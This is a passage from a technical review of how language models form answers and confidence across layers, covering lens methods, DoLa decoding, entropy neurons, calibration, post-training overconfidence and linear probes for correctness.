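
change of mind = min(0, final margin) − lowest margin

The score is zero if the wrong answer never leads. If the margin falls to −2 and ends at +1, the score is 0 − (−2) = 2. If it ends at −0.5 after the same fall, the score is 1.5, so a model can score high without reaching the right answer. A second measure records the layer from which the right answer stays ahead.

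Tempting wrong answers generally raised both measures, but the change-of-mind score did not follow this pattern on questions about gender stereotypes or the validity of logical arguments. On the questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting wrong city in its middle layers and the right one later. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B the right one. Mid-sized models tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores, whether or not the wrong answer was tempting.

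Word frequency could explain part of the result for capitals. The tempting city was always the largest in its state or country, so its name is often more common than the capital's. A lens biased towards common words would rank Chicago above Springfield in the middle layers, but Paris above Marseilles. Hu and colleagues got similar results with the tuned lens on the models that had one, which makes the finding more credible. But they did not subtract a matched prompt, as Deng did, or test the preference by moving hidden states.

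Hu and colleagues also used the layer-by-layer measures to predict people's accuracy, response times, typing corrections and mouse movements. For many combinations of model and task, adding a measure of change across layers to the final-layer measures improved the predictions. The same questions may therefore be difficult for both people and models, even if they reach their answers in different ways.

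Hu and colleagues found that the largest models they tested settled on the right answer earlier, while Deng found that larger Qwen2.5 models settled later in relative depth. The tasks and models differ, so neither trend is necessarily general.

### Using early layers to correct the final answer

If right answers gain probability late, comparing the final layer with an earlier one should help to identify them. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, based a method for generating text on this idea. In their example, "Seattle" is a likely continuation at every layer when a model has to name the capital of Washington State, while "Olympia", the right answer, gains probability only in higher layers. DoLa scores each token by how much its probability has grown:

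score(v) = log(p_final(v) / p_early(v))

A softmax turns these scores into new probabilities. Suppose the early layer gives Seattle 0.5 and Olympia 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Seattle's probability stays the same, while Olympia's grows sixfold. If these are the only candidates, the new probabilities are 14 percent for Seattle and 86 percent for Olympia.

DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, because otherwise a nonsense word that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100. For each new token, it chooses the early layer whose distribution differs most from the final one, within a range of layers selected on validation data. For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with misconceptions, that range was the second half of the network, so "early" only means earlier than the last layer.

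Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one right option from 25.6 to 32.2 percent. On questions with several right options, the right options' combined share of the score rose from 40.6 to 63.8 percent. The researchers tested only first-generation LLaMA models.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models and found a flaw in the original scoring. It had added up the raw scores without applying the softmax, which can favour or penalise an answer for its length. With the correct calculation, the second improvement for LLaMA-7B was from 41 to 52 percent, about half the original gain. Most newer models did not improve, even with the best settings:

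| Model | One right option: normal | One right option: DoLa | Share on right options: normal | Share on right options: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26% | 32% | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23% | 26% | 37% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 49% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 32% | 32% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 58% | 51% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 63% | 46% |

On a second test, in which models choose the factual continuation of a news text, LLaMA-7B gained 5 points and no other model gained more than 1.

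Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa fails because right and wrong answers often become readable at the same layer. Suppose the early layer gives both Seattle and Olympia a probability of 0.0001. Dividing both answers' final probabilities by that number leaves Seattle ahead, with 62.5 percent to Olympia's 37.5. The method can help only if the early layer prefers the wrong answer. If late layers promote the wrong answer, as they did on negated prompts, DoLa would make the error worse.

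Researchers are still adjusting how they choose the early layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses attention to select it. A better choice will not help much on prompts where no candidate layer provides a useful contrast.

Da Silva and colleagues also found variation between models with two methods other than DoLa, function vectors and task vectors. Both methods extract a state from prompts with worked examples and insert it into a prompt without any. The tests covered up to 36 models and 11 tasks, such as naming antonyms and translating words. In only 20 percent of the combinations of model and task, function vectors with default settings recovered at least 90 percent of the accuracy that five worked examples give. An extensive search for better settings raised this share to 52 percent. For task vectors, the share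 was 35 percent. The best layer for inserting the state also varied widely between models and tasks.

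## At which layers does confidence in the next token form?

A model's top-ranked token can stop changing many layers before that token has most of the probability. Suppose the lens ranks "15" first from layer 20 of 32 onwards, and gives it a probability of 0.35 at layer 20, 0.95 at layer 29 and 0.80 at layer 32. The commitment depth is 20, but most of the rise in confidence comes after that, and confidence falls over the last three layers. *HyperLens* (2026) calls this kind of layer-by-layer curve a confidence trajectory.

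In lens readings, the output distribution usually starts to narrow about halfway through the network. The last few layers can then raise or lower confidence without changing the top token. The evidence for this late adjustment is stronger because it includes experiments that alter single neurons, while the evidence for the halfway narrowing comes mostly from lens readings.

### How the distribution narrows

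*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) divides the layers of a language model into four overlapping stages, based on models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer ruins the output |
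| Feature engineering | Work out meaning in context | Probes for word meaning do best here, but lens entropy is still high |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate tokens | Lens entropy falls and "prediction neurons" become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | "Suppression neurons" become common and MLP outputs grow |

The researchers identified prediction and suppression neurons by multiplying each MLP neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Prediction neurons appear from about the middle of the network and are most common about 85% of the way through, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. Both kinds can increase confidence, because the leading token becomes more probable when its own logit rises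 or its rivals' logits fall.

The entropy curve and the neuron counts both use the unembedding, so they would miss candidates that the middle layers store in other directions. Lad and colleagues avoided this problem in a third experiment by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network consistently lowered the entropy of the final output. The repeated layers receive inputs unlike those in training, but the result shows without a lens that later layers can sharpen the output.

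No single middle layer seems essential for choosing the next token. When Lad and colleagues deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-token accuracy. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage.

The tuned lens also shows predictions narrowing gradually, but starting from very common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied it to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Almost 80 percent of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. The researchers call this "guess-then-refine".

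Calling these early predictions "guesses" may overstate what the early layers do. When a hidden state contains little information about the context, a tuned lens learns to output roughly the average final prediction, in which common tokens are the most likely. The lens would therefore show "the" or a comma even if the early layers did nothing to promote them. However, Gupta and colleagues tested variations of the lens and concluded that its readings do reflect information in the early layers. Either way, these predictions are unlikely to be confident, because the ten most common tokens together make up only about a quarter of ordinary text.

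For multiple-choice questions, the set of possible answers can be read from earlier layers than the answer itself. The letters A to D reach the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the top-ranked letter then changes between layers. Gupta and colleagues checked this in Pythia-6.9B by copying the state at the answer position from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied it at a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options in the top ranks. This is good evidence of when the model settles on a type of answer, but it can't show when the model settles on B rather than C, because the two tasks have no answers in common.

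The depth at which confidence forms also depends on the token. Function words and punctuation reach the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. In a correct answer of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token takes more layers than the rest, so averaging over the whole answer would make the model seem to settle earlier than it does on the first token. It is less clear whether easier questions need fewer layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues) found only limited evidence of this in pretrained models that answered questions about family relationships.

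### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer change how confident a model is with almost no effect on which token it ranks first. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how these "entropy neurons" work. They act through the final normalisation, which in Llama models is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √(mean of the squared entries of h)

Suppose the state is h = (2, 0, 0) and there are two tokens, A and B, whose rows in the unembedding are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The root mean square of h is √(4/3) ≈ 1.15, so the normalised state is (1.73, 0, 0). Trained models also multiply each entry by a learned weight, which this example leaves out. The logits are 3.46 for A and 0 for B, which gives A a probability of 97 percent.

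Now suppose a neuron adds 4 to the third entry. Neither token's row uses that entry, but the root mean square rises to 2.58, so the normalisation shrinks the other entries.

| State | Divided by | Logits of A and B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1.15 | 3.46 and 0 | 97% |
| (2, 0, 4) | 2.58 | 1.55 and 0 | 82% |
| (2, 0, 4), with the divisor kept at 1.15 | 1.15 | 3.46 and 0 | 97% |

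The neuron has made the model less confident without changing the ranking. Researchers can overlook such a neuron because direct logit attribution usually keeps the divisor fixed, which makes the neuron's contribution to both logits zero, as the last row shows. Measuring commitment depth would not detect it either.

Real unembeddings allow this mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the state has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues looked for last-layer neurons with large output weights and little direct effect on the logits, and found that these neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Training penalises large weights, so the size of these neurons' weights suggests that the neurons are useful.

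To test the mechanism, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the test with the divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B.

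One of the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small seems to limit the loss from confident mistakes. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but reduces it when the model is confident and wrong. In one text, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation makes the loss smaller than it would otherwise be.

The same neuron matters most when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model becomes very confident during the copy because it only has to continue a sequence it has already seen. When they held the neuron at its average level from the passage's first occurrence, entropy during the copy fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more confident.

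They then disabled three attention heads in the middle layers that detect repetition, and the neuron's activation fell almost to its level before the repetition began. One could therefore reasonably say that confidence forms either in the middle layers, which detect the repetition, or in the last layer, where the neuron adjusts the confidence.

### Token-frequency neurons

A second group of neurons changes confidence by moving the output towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. When a model has little idea what comes next, these frequencies are a reasonable fallback. In a simplified form, the neuron adds the same multiple of each token's log frequency to its logit:

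new logit(v) = logit(v) + α · log frequency(v)

Suppose a rare token has a logit 2 higher than a token that is 20 times as common, giving it 88 percent of their combined probability. With α = 0.5, the common token's logit rises by about 1.5 relative to the rare one's, and the rare token's share falls to 62 percent. With α = 1, the common token becomes the more likely of the two, with 73 percent. Unlike the entropy neuron in the previous example, this kind of neuron can change the answer as well as the confidence.

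Stolfo and colleagues tested this in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. They replaced single neurons' activations with their average values, then cancelled the part of the resulting change that lay along the frequency direction. Cancelling that part reduced the effect on the loss for the five neurons they selected, so part of these neurons' influence comes from shifting the output along that direction.

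One of these neurons lowers the logits of common tokens yet brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies, the opposite of what the formula suggests. This is possible because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies.

### The late correction of confidence

Entropy neurons show that the last layer can adjust confidence on its own. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, argue that the adjustment extends over several layers. They applied the logit lens to four models answering multiple-choice questions, and measured accuracy and expected calibration error at every layer. In Phi-2, whose last layer is layer 31, accuracy stayed close to chance until about layer 22, then rose until about layer 26. Calibration error rose until about layer 28 and then fell. They found similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

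On this reading, the model's answer forms first, then confidence in it rises too high, and finally that confidence falls closer to the model's actual accuracy. The pattern was clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy kept rising gradually, so changes in confidence are harder to separate from changes in the answer.

A layer that can't distinguish four options gives each a probability of about 0.25 and is right about 25 percent of the time, so its calibration error is close to zero. The error can rise only once the lens gives one option a higher probability than the others. The later fall in error is more informative about the model than this rise, because accuracy hardly changes during the fall.

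Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the directions with the least effect on the logits are responsible. They removed these directions by rebuilding the unembedding without its smallest 5, 10 or 15 percent of singular values. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, and calibration error rose or fell slightly. They conclude that these directions play only a supporting role.

However, this test can't rule out entropy neurons. The normalisation comes before the unembedding, so changing the unembedding doesn't stop a vector in an ignored direction from increasing the divisor. In the example with tokens A and B, the unembedding already ignores the third entry, so deleting that entry from the unembedding would leave A at 82 percent. To remove the effect, the researchers would have to delete the entry from the state before normalising it.

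Their second intervention was more direct. Joshi and colleagues averaged the changes that the last three layers make to the state, after scaling each change to length 1:

c = average of (h(l) − h(l−1)) / |h(l) − h(l−1)|, for l = 29, 30 and 31

Adding a small multiple of a "calibration direction" to Phi-2's residual stream lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed on humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA. The approach did not work on Mistral or Llama-2.

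Many vectors that hardly affect the answer logits could reduce an overconfident model's calibration error. This is a simpler explanation for the result, which the researchers see as evidence of a separate subspace that regulates confidence. In the earlier example, adding 4 to the third entry lowered the probability of A from 97 to 82 percent. If the model is right on 82 percent of such prompts, the calibration error falls from 0.15 to zero, although the added vector contains no information about which answers are right.

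Random vectors of the same length are the natural control. AUROC would also help, because it barely changes when every answer becomes less confident by a similar amount. If the calibration direction improved AUROC, it would be doing more than reducing confidence in every answer.

### Calibration in other languages

The last layer is not always the best calibrated. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in many languages. LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6 percent in English and averaged 23.1 percent across 14 other languages.

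They then used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's final answer across the layers. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in the late-intermediate layers, starting at layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model. The same pattern appeared in all eight families and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

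Choosing the best of 32 layers will always produce some apparent improvement, but the best layer is unlikely to fall in the same region in every family by chance. The researchers suggest that the last layers adapt the output to English at the expense of other languages. This fits their data, but they did not test it by changing those layers. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language, including English. If the last layers worsen calibration in both models, they must lower confidence too far in LLaMA3 and raise it too far in Aya.

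The English result seems to conflict with the late peak in calibration error that Joshi and colleagues found, also in a Llama 3 model. One reason is that Joshi and colleagues compare a layer's confidence with the accuracy of that layer's own answer, while Zhou and colleagues compare the probability a layer gives to the final answer with the accuracy of the final answer.

Suppose an early layer gives each of four options 0.25, and the final answer is right 61 percent of the time, as LLaMA3's was in English. The calibration error at that layer is zero by the first measure and 0.36 by the second. This explains why the first study shows low error in the early layers and the second shows high error. It doesn't explain why the studies also disagree about the last few layers, where the top answer has mostly settled and the measures should nearly agree. Differences in prompts or model versions may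 explain that disagreement.

The final probabilities may not be the best source of calibrated confidence in languages other than English. Zhou and colleagues improved calibration without retraining by selecting, for each language, layers that had been better calibrated than the last one and averaging their confidence readings.

### More confident errors after post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can make a model much more confident in its wrong answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 such errors, and the tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

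Part of this increase occurs because the tuned models give more confident answers overall, both right and wrong. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure. By the paper's counts, it rose from 3–4 percent in the base models to 11–26 percent in the tuned ones. This increase is smaller but still serious for anyone who uses high probability as a sign that an answer is right.

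The exact size of the increase is uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, it was 35-fold in the main comparison and 10-fold in a second experiment with the same questions. But in both experiments, every tuned model made more confident errors than its base model.

The second experiment tested whether the chat template, the fixed formatting around a user's message, causes the increase in confident errors. Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the changed weights contribute. But removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85 percent in LLaMA-3-8B. The same weights can therefore produce very different confidence when only the prompt format changes. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the weights, which their counts don't support for every model.

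The researchers also followed one public series of models, Tülu 3, through each stage of training, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| After this stage | Confident errors | Entropy at the first answer token (nats) | Margin over the second-ranked token |
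|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

(One nat is about 1.44 bits.) Confidence increases at each step, and no single stage accounts for the whole increase. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so their length does not explain the trend.

DPO has a feature that could encourage this. Its loss for one pair of answers is

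loss = −log σ(β · d)

where σ is the logistic function, β is a positive constant, and d measures how much more the model favours the better answer than it did before this training. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so there is always some pressure to increase it, although the pressure fades. Huang and colleagues added an upper limit, which is lower when the original model was less certain. After one pass through the training data, the limit reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors only from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, it reduced them from 2,409 to 1,559. Unlimited growth therefore matters mainly in long training, and the result says nothing about which layers cause it.

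### Do the last layers cause the overconfidence?

Huang and colleagues conclude from logit lens readings that overconfidence arises only in the late layers. In Mistral-7B, the margin between the top two tokens stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26 of 32. It then rose above 4 within three layers, starting at a relative depth of about 0.85. The margin followed nearly the same curve for right and wrong answers, which the researchers interpret to mean that there is no early warning.

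Part of this result is guaranteed because the analysis included only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95. For a one-token answer, the runner-up can have a probability of at most 0.05, so the final margin must be at least log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Both groups therefore had to end with large margins, and a sample without this selection might have shown a difference.

Only the depth at which the margin rises is informative, and the plain logit lens makes that depth hard to interpret. The lens shows flat margins before depth 0.85, but the earlier states may already contain an answer that the unembedding can't decode. Justified and unjustified confidence also appear at the same depth in both the base and tuned models, as expected if 0.85 is simply where Mistral's answers become readable.

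The paper's appendix contains evidence of differences at earlier layers. At layer 16, lens entropy was 2.72 standard deviations lower in the tuned model than in the base model. Linear probes could also partly separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones at layer 8. Post-training therefore seems to change the middle layers too, even if the margin becomes visible only near the final layer.

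*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) also finds that right and wrong answers develop at similar depths. It used a different lens, the tuned lens, and did not select for confidence. The study covered five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, some in more than one version, and treated wrong answers as uncertain ones. On average, the probability of the chosen option rose sharply at about the same layers whether the option was right or wrong, but levelled off lower when it was wrong.

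Wrong answers tend to settle at slightly later layers than correct ones. Kim and colleagues list 85 correlations between being wrong and committing later, and 81 are positive. Most are weak, with 58 below 0.3 and the highest at 0.48, so commitment depth is a poor way to detect a wrong answer in a single case.

Treating wrong answers as uncertain ones may understate the difference between certain and uncertain answers. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence or a right one with low confidence, and both would make the two average curves more alike. Sorting the questions by the entropy of the model's final output would test uncertainty more directly. The tuned lens also tends to show the final answer too early, which may bring the curves closer together in the middle layers.

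Researchers could test the claim about post-training without a lens by swapping the last five layers of a base model with those of its tuned version, since the two have the same architecture. If the late layers cause the overconfidence, most of the confident errors should move with them. Mismatched layers could change confidence at any depth, so a separate swap of five middle layers would show whether the effect is specific to the end of the network.

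## Where does a model represent whether its answer is correct?

Linear probes can partly predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. They usually work best in layers about half to three quarters of the way through the network, with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on factual questions. Studies agree fairly well on that range of layers, but not on what the probes detect. Question difficulty explains much of the probes' success, and the model's own output often predicts correctness nearly as well.

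### From true statements to a model's own answers

Early work studied statements rather than answers. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones, which worked better than using output probabilities. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found a linear direction that separated true from false statements across different subject areas.

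A model's own errors are probably harder to detect than false statements that a researcher writes. A researcher can write "The capital of Illinois is Boston", which a model would hardly ever produce. When a model answers "Chicago", its computation has scored Chicago above Springfield, so its internal state may look much like the state behind a correct answer.

In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to detect errors in models' answers. The classifiers read the model's state at the exact answer tokens ("Chicago" in this example, not the full stop after it) and detected errors better than existing methods. But they generalized only between tasks that need similar skills, which is evidence against a single, general signal for truth.

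A probe can read the state before the model answers, after it answers, or after a candidate answer that the researcher supplies. These designs measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### Before the answer

A probe at the end of a question can only predict whether the model will answer correctly, because there is no answer to assess yet.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained probes to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts of news events, made from retrieved articles, would turn out to be right. Of the probes on all 36 layers, those on layers 19 to 24 (a relative depth of 0.53 to 0.67) best separated right from wrong forecasts. The probes already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The final probe, which reads layer 21 late in the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.756. The model's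 stated probability scored 0.758, so the probe was no better at picking out errors, though it was better calibrated.

Some of the early signal may only reflect whether the articles contain the answer, but this can't explain the whole result. The model was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the articles contained the answer and 26 to 33 percent when they didn't. If accuracy is 90 percent with the answer, 30 percent without it and 37 percent overall, about 12 percent of prompts contain the answer. Predicting success only from whether the answer is present would then give an AUROC of about 0.63.

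In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used a more detailed label, the share of right answers when a model answers the same question 50 times. They trained a probe to predict this share from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55 percent of the variance on test questions. They highlight layer 21 of 28, a relative depth of 0.75. The prompt did not mention confidence, so the signal doesn't depend on asking the model how confident it is.

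### After the answer

Once the answer is part of the text, the state can also contain information about the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the states before and after the answer in five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One probe read the last token of a prompt that asked the model, before it answered, how likely it was to succeed. The other read the last token of a prompt that showed the answer and asked how likely it was to be right.

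| Type of question | AUROC before answering | AUROC after answering |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.668 |

On factual questions, the calibration error also fell, from 0.161 to 0.104. The best probes had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.15 higher than those of the models' stated confidence.

Calibration was typically best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the last layers. This range is approximate because Kale tested every eighth layer and averaged over models of different depths. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama 3.1 8B but a quarter of the way through the 64-layer Qwen3-32B.

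The state before the answer contains more information than the first probe recovered. Kale trained another predictor on the same early states, this time to reproduce the later probe's estimates instead of the right-or-wrong labels. Its AUROC on factual questions was 0.731, compared with 0.696 for the first probe and 0.756 for the later one. The new training targets can't add information to the early states. They probably help because an estimate such as 0.6 is more informative than a right-or-wrong label.

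Probes outperform output probabilities most clearly in mathematical reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's internal state after its reasoning and just before its final answer. On competition problems unlike those in its training data, a probe at layer 18 of 36 had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the average probability of the response's tokens. In a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865, but the model's stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe after rescaling.

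The state after an answer may also record how predictable the answer's words were. The forum post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports a small experiment on Llama-3.2-1B in which a linear map from the state at each token predicted the logit the model had given that token one step earlier. The R² was above 0.6 in the second half of the network, except in the last layer. Common words tend to have higher logits, so some of this could come from the word's identity. Either way, a probe that reads the state after an answer has to be compared with the answer's probability before it counts as evidence of a separate judgement.

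### Over a supplied answer

In the third design, a researcher adds each candidate answer to the question in turn, for example "Springfield" and then "Chicago", and reads the model's state at the end of each text. A probe has to tell the candidates apart and can't rely on the question's difficulty, because every question contributes one right answer and the same number of wrong ones.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) claimed that a simple probe identifies correct answers much better than the model's own probabilities. They scaled all states to length 1, then averaged the difference between the states for right and wrong candidates over 50 questions with known answers, which gave them a direction. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose state had the largest dot product with this direction. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 48 to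 80 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 28.7 to 80.4 percent on TruthfulQA. When scoring individual answers to science questions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability.

One study concluded that the best place to read correctness is 65 to 70 percent of the way through the network. But it tested only depths from 60 to 90 percent, so it could not have found a peak before 60 percent. In the smallest Llama model, reading correctness worked best at 60 percent, the lowest depth tested.

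### Is the hidden state better than the model's output?

The gains that Armstrong and colleagues report depend on a weak baseline. It scored each answer by the average log-probability of its words, without showing the model the other options, so the score depends heavily on wording. Suppose a model gives "mitochondria" a total probability of 0.6, split equally between three phrasings, and gives 0.25 to a wrong answer with only one usual phrasing. Each correct phrasing then gets only 0.20, so the wrong answer ranks above the phrasing in the test, although the model would normally answer correctly. The direction could recover from the hidden state what this baseline missed, but a prompt that shows the model all the options and asks for a letter might recover it too.

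The large gain on TruthfulQA is also weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. True answers in that test often deny a popular belief, so a direction learned from its examples might detect denial or caution instead of truth. A direction learned from TruthfulQA itself raised accuracy on the test by 38 to 52 points, but one learned from science questions raised it by only 5 to 13, which is less than we would expect from a general signal for correctness.

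Armstrong and colleagues attribute such failures to models using separate, nearly perpendicular directions for different kinds of correctness. However, noise contributes to the low cosines between their directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average difference was 8.1 times as long as the typical spread of a single entry, and averaging 50 vectors of pure noise with 2,048 entries would already give a ratio of about 6.4. The transfer results don't depend on this calculation, and they also support separate directions. The science direction made accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, 11 to 27 points worse than the baseline.

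The direction did not improve accuracy when the model wrote its own candidate answers. Armstrong and colleagues had the model generate five answers to each trivia question, then used the science direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's default answer and 46.7 percent for always picking the best of the five.

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) also finds that when the model is asked directly whether an answer is correct, its hidden state predicts correctness only slightly better than its output does. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear readout of the hidden state had an AUROC of 0.779 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 0.757 for the model's yes-or-no verdict. On trivia questions, the figures were 0.840 and 0.838.

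The same study also changed the question to "Is this answer incorrect?" The verdict's AUROC on MMLU fell to 0.351, because "yes" now meant the opposite. The readout's AUROC stayed at 0.733, and was 0.767 after the researchers removed directions associated with negation. The hidden state therefore seems to contain a signal of the answer's correctness that is partly separate from the word the model is about to output, but that signal is hardly more accurate than the verdict.

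| Study | Label | Position | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | Forecast is right | End of prompt | 19–24 of 36 | AUROC about 0.76 |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | Maths answer is right | Just before the final answer | 18 of 36 | AUROC 0.894, ECE 0.083 |
| Miao and Ungar | Share of 50 answers that are right | End of prompt | 21 of 28 | R² up to 0.55 |
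| Kale | Factual answer is right | Before the answer | About 16–24, varying depth | AUROC 0.696, ECE 0.161 |
| Kale | Factual answer is right | After the answer | About 16–24, varying depth | AUROC 0.756, ECE 0.104 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Candidate is right | End of supplied answer | Relative depth 0.56–0.70 | AUROC 0.693 |

### Difficulty, topic and recall

A probe that reads only the question can predict correctness well by detecting how hard the question is. If a model correctly answers 60 percent of questions about famous people and 20 percent of those about obscure people, a probe for fame will predict correctness even if the model's state contains no assessment of its answer.

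*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests whether a hidden-state probe predicts correctness better than features of the prompt and a coarse difficulty category do. The probe was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate, and it was 2.5 points less accurate on one group of questions, but these differences were within the noise. The paper did find a clear internal signal for whether the model would refuse to answer. It plausibly suggests that the model has to represent refusal because refusing is its own decision, but doesn't have to represent correctness, which also depends on the world.

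The choice of task can also make a probe look impressive. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes a task where the label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed database. The identifier alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.983, and adding hidden states to signals from the output raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 in Qwen and 0.060 in Llama, so the hidden states contained information that the output signals lacked.

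In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a probe's success is specific to the model. They used one model's state at the end of a question, such as Llama 3.1 8B's, to predict whether another model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, would answer the same question correctly. Llama's states can't contain knowledge that only Qwen has, so a probe on them has to rely on the question or on knowledge that the two models share.

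On complete test sets, the other models' states usually predicted whether a model's answer was correct as well as its own states did. Gemma-2-9B's own states had a small lead on factual questions, but they were also the best at predicting the other models' successes, which suggests that they simply represent questions better.

However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, which hides any signal specific to one model. On the questions where they disagreed, a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. With a stronger model added to the comparison, the AUROC advantage averaged 0.015 to 0.034 across layers. The advantage was near zero in early layers, became reliably positive at a relative depth of about 0.25 to 0.40, and then grew. In mathematics, no layer showed a consistent advantage.

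This is the best evidence that part of the correctness signal is specific to each model, but the measured advantage is probably too large. A probe trained on Llama's states to predict Qwen's success learns to rely on signs that Llama will succeed, because the two models usually succeed on the same questions. When only one of them succeeds, those signs mislead the probe. The gap therefore reflects the errors caused by Llama's signal as well as the extra information in Qwen's own states.

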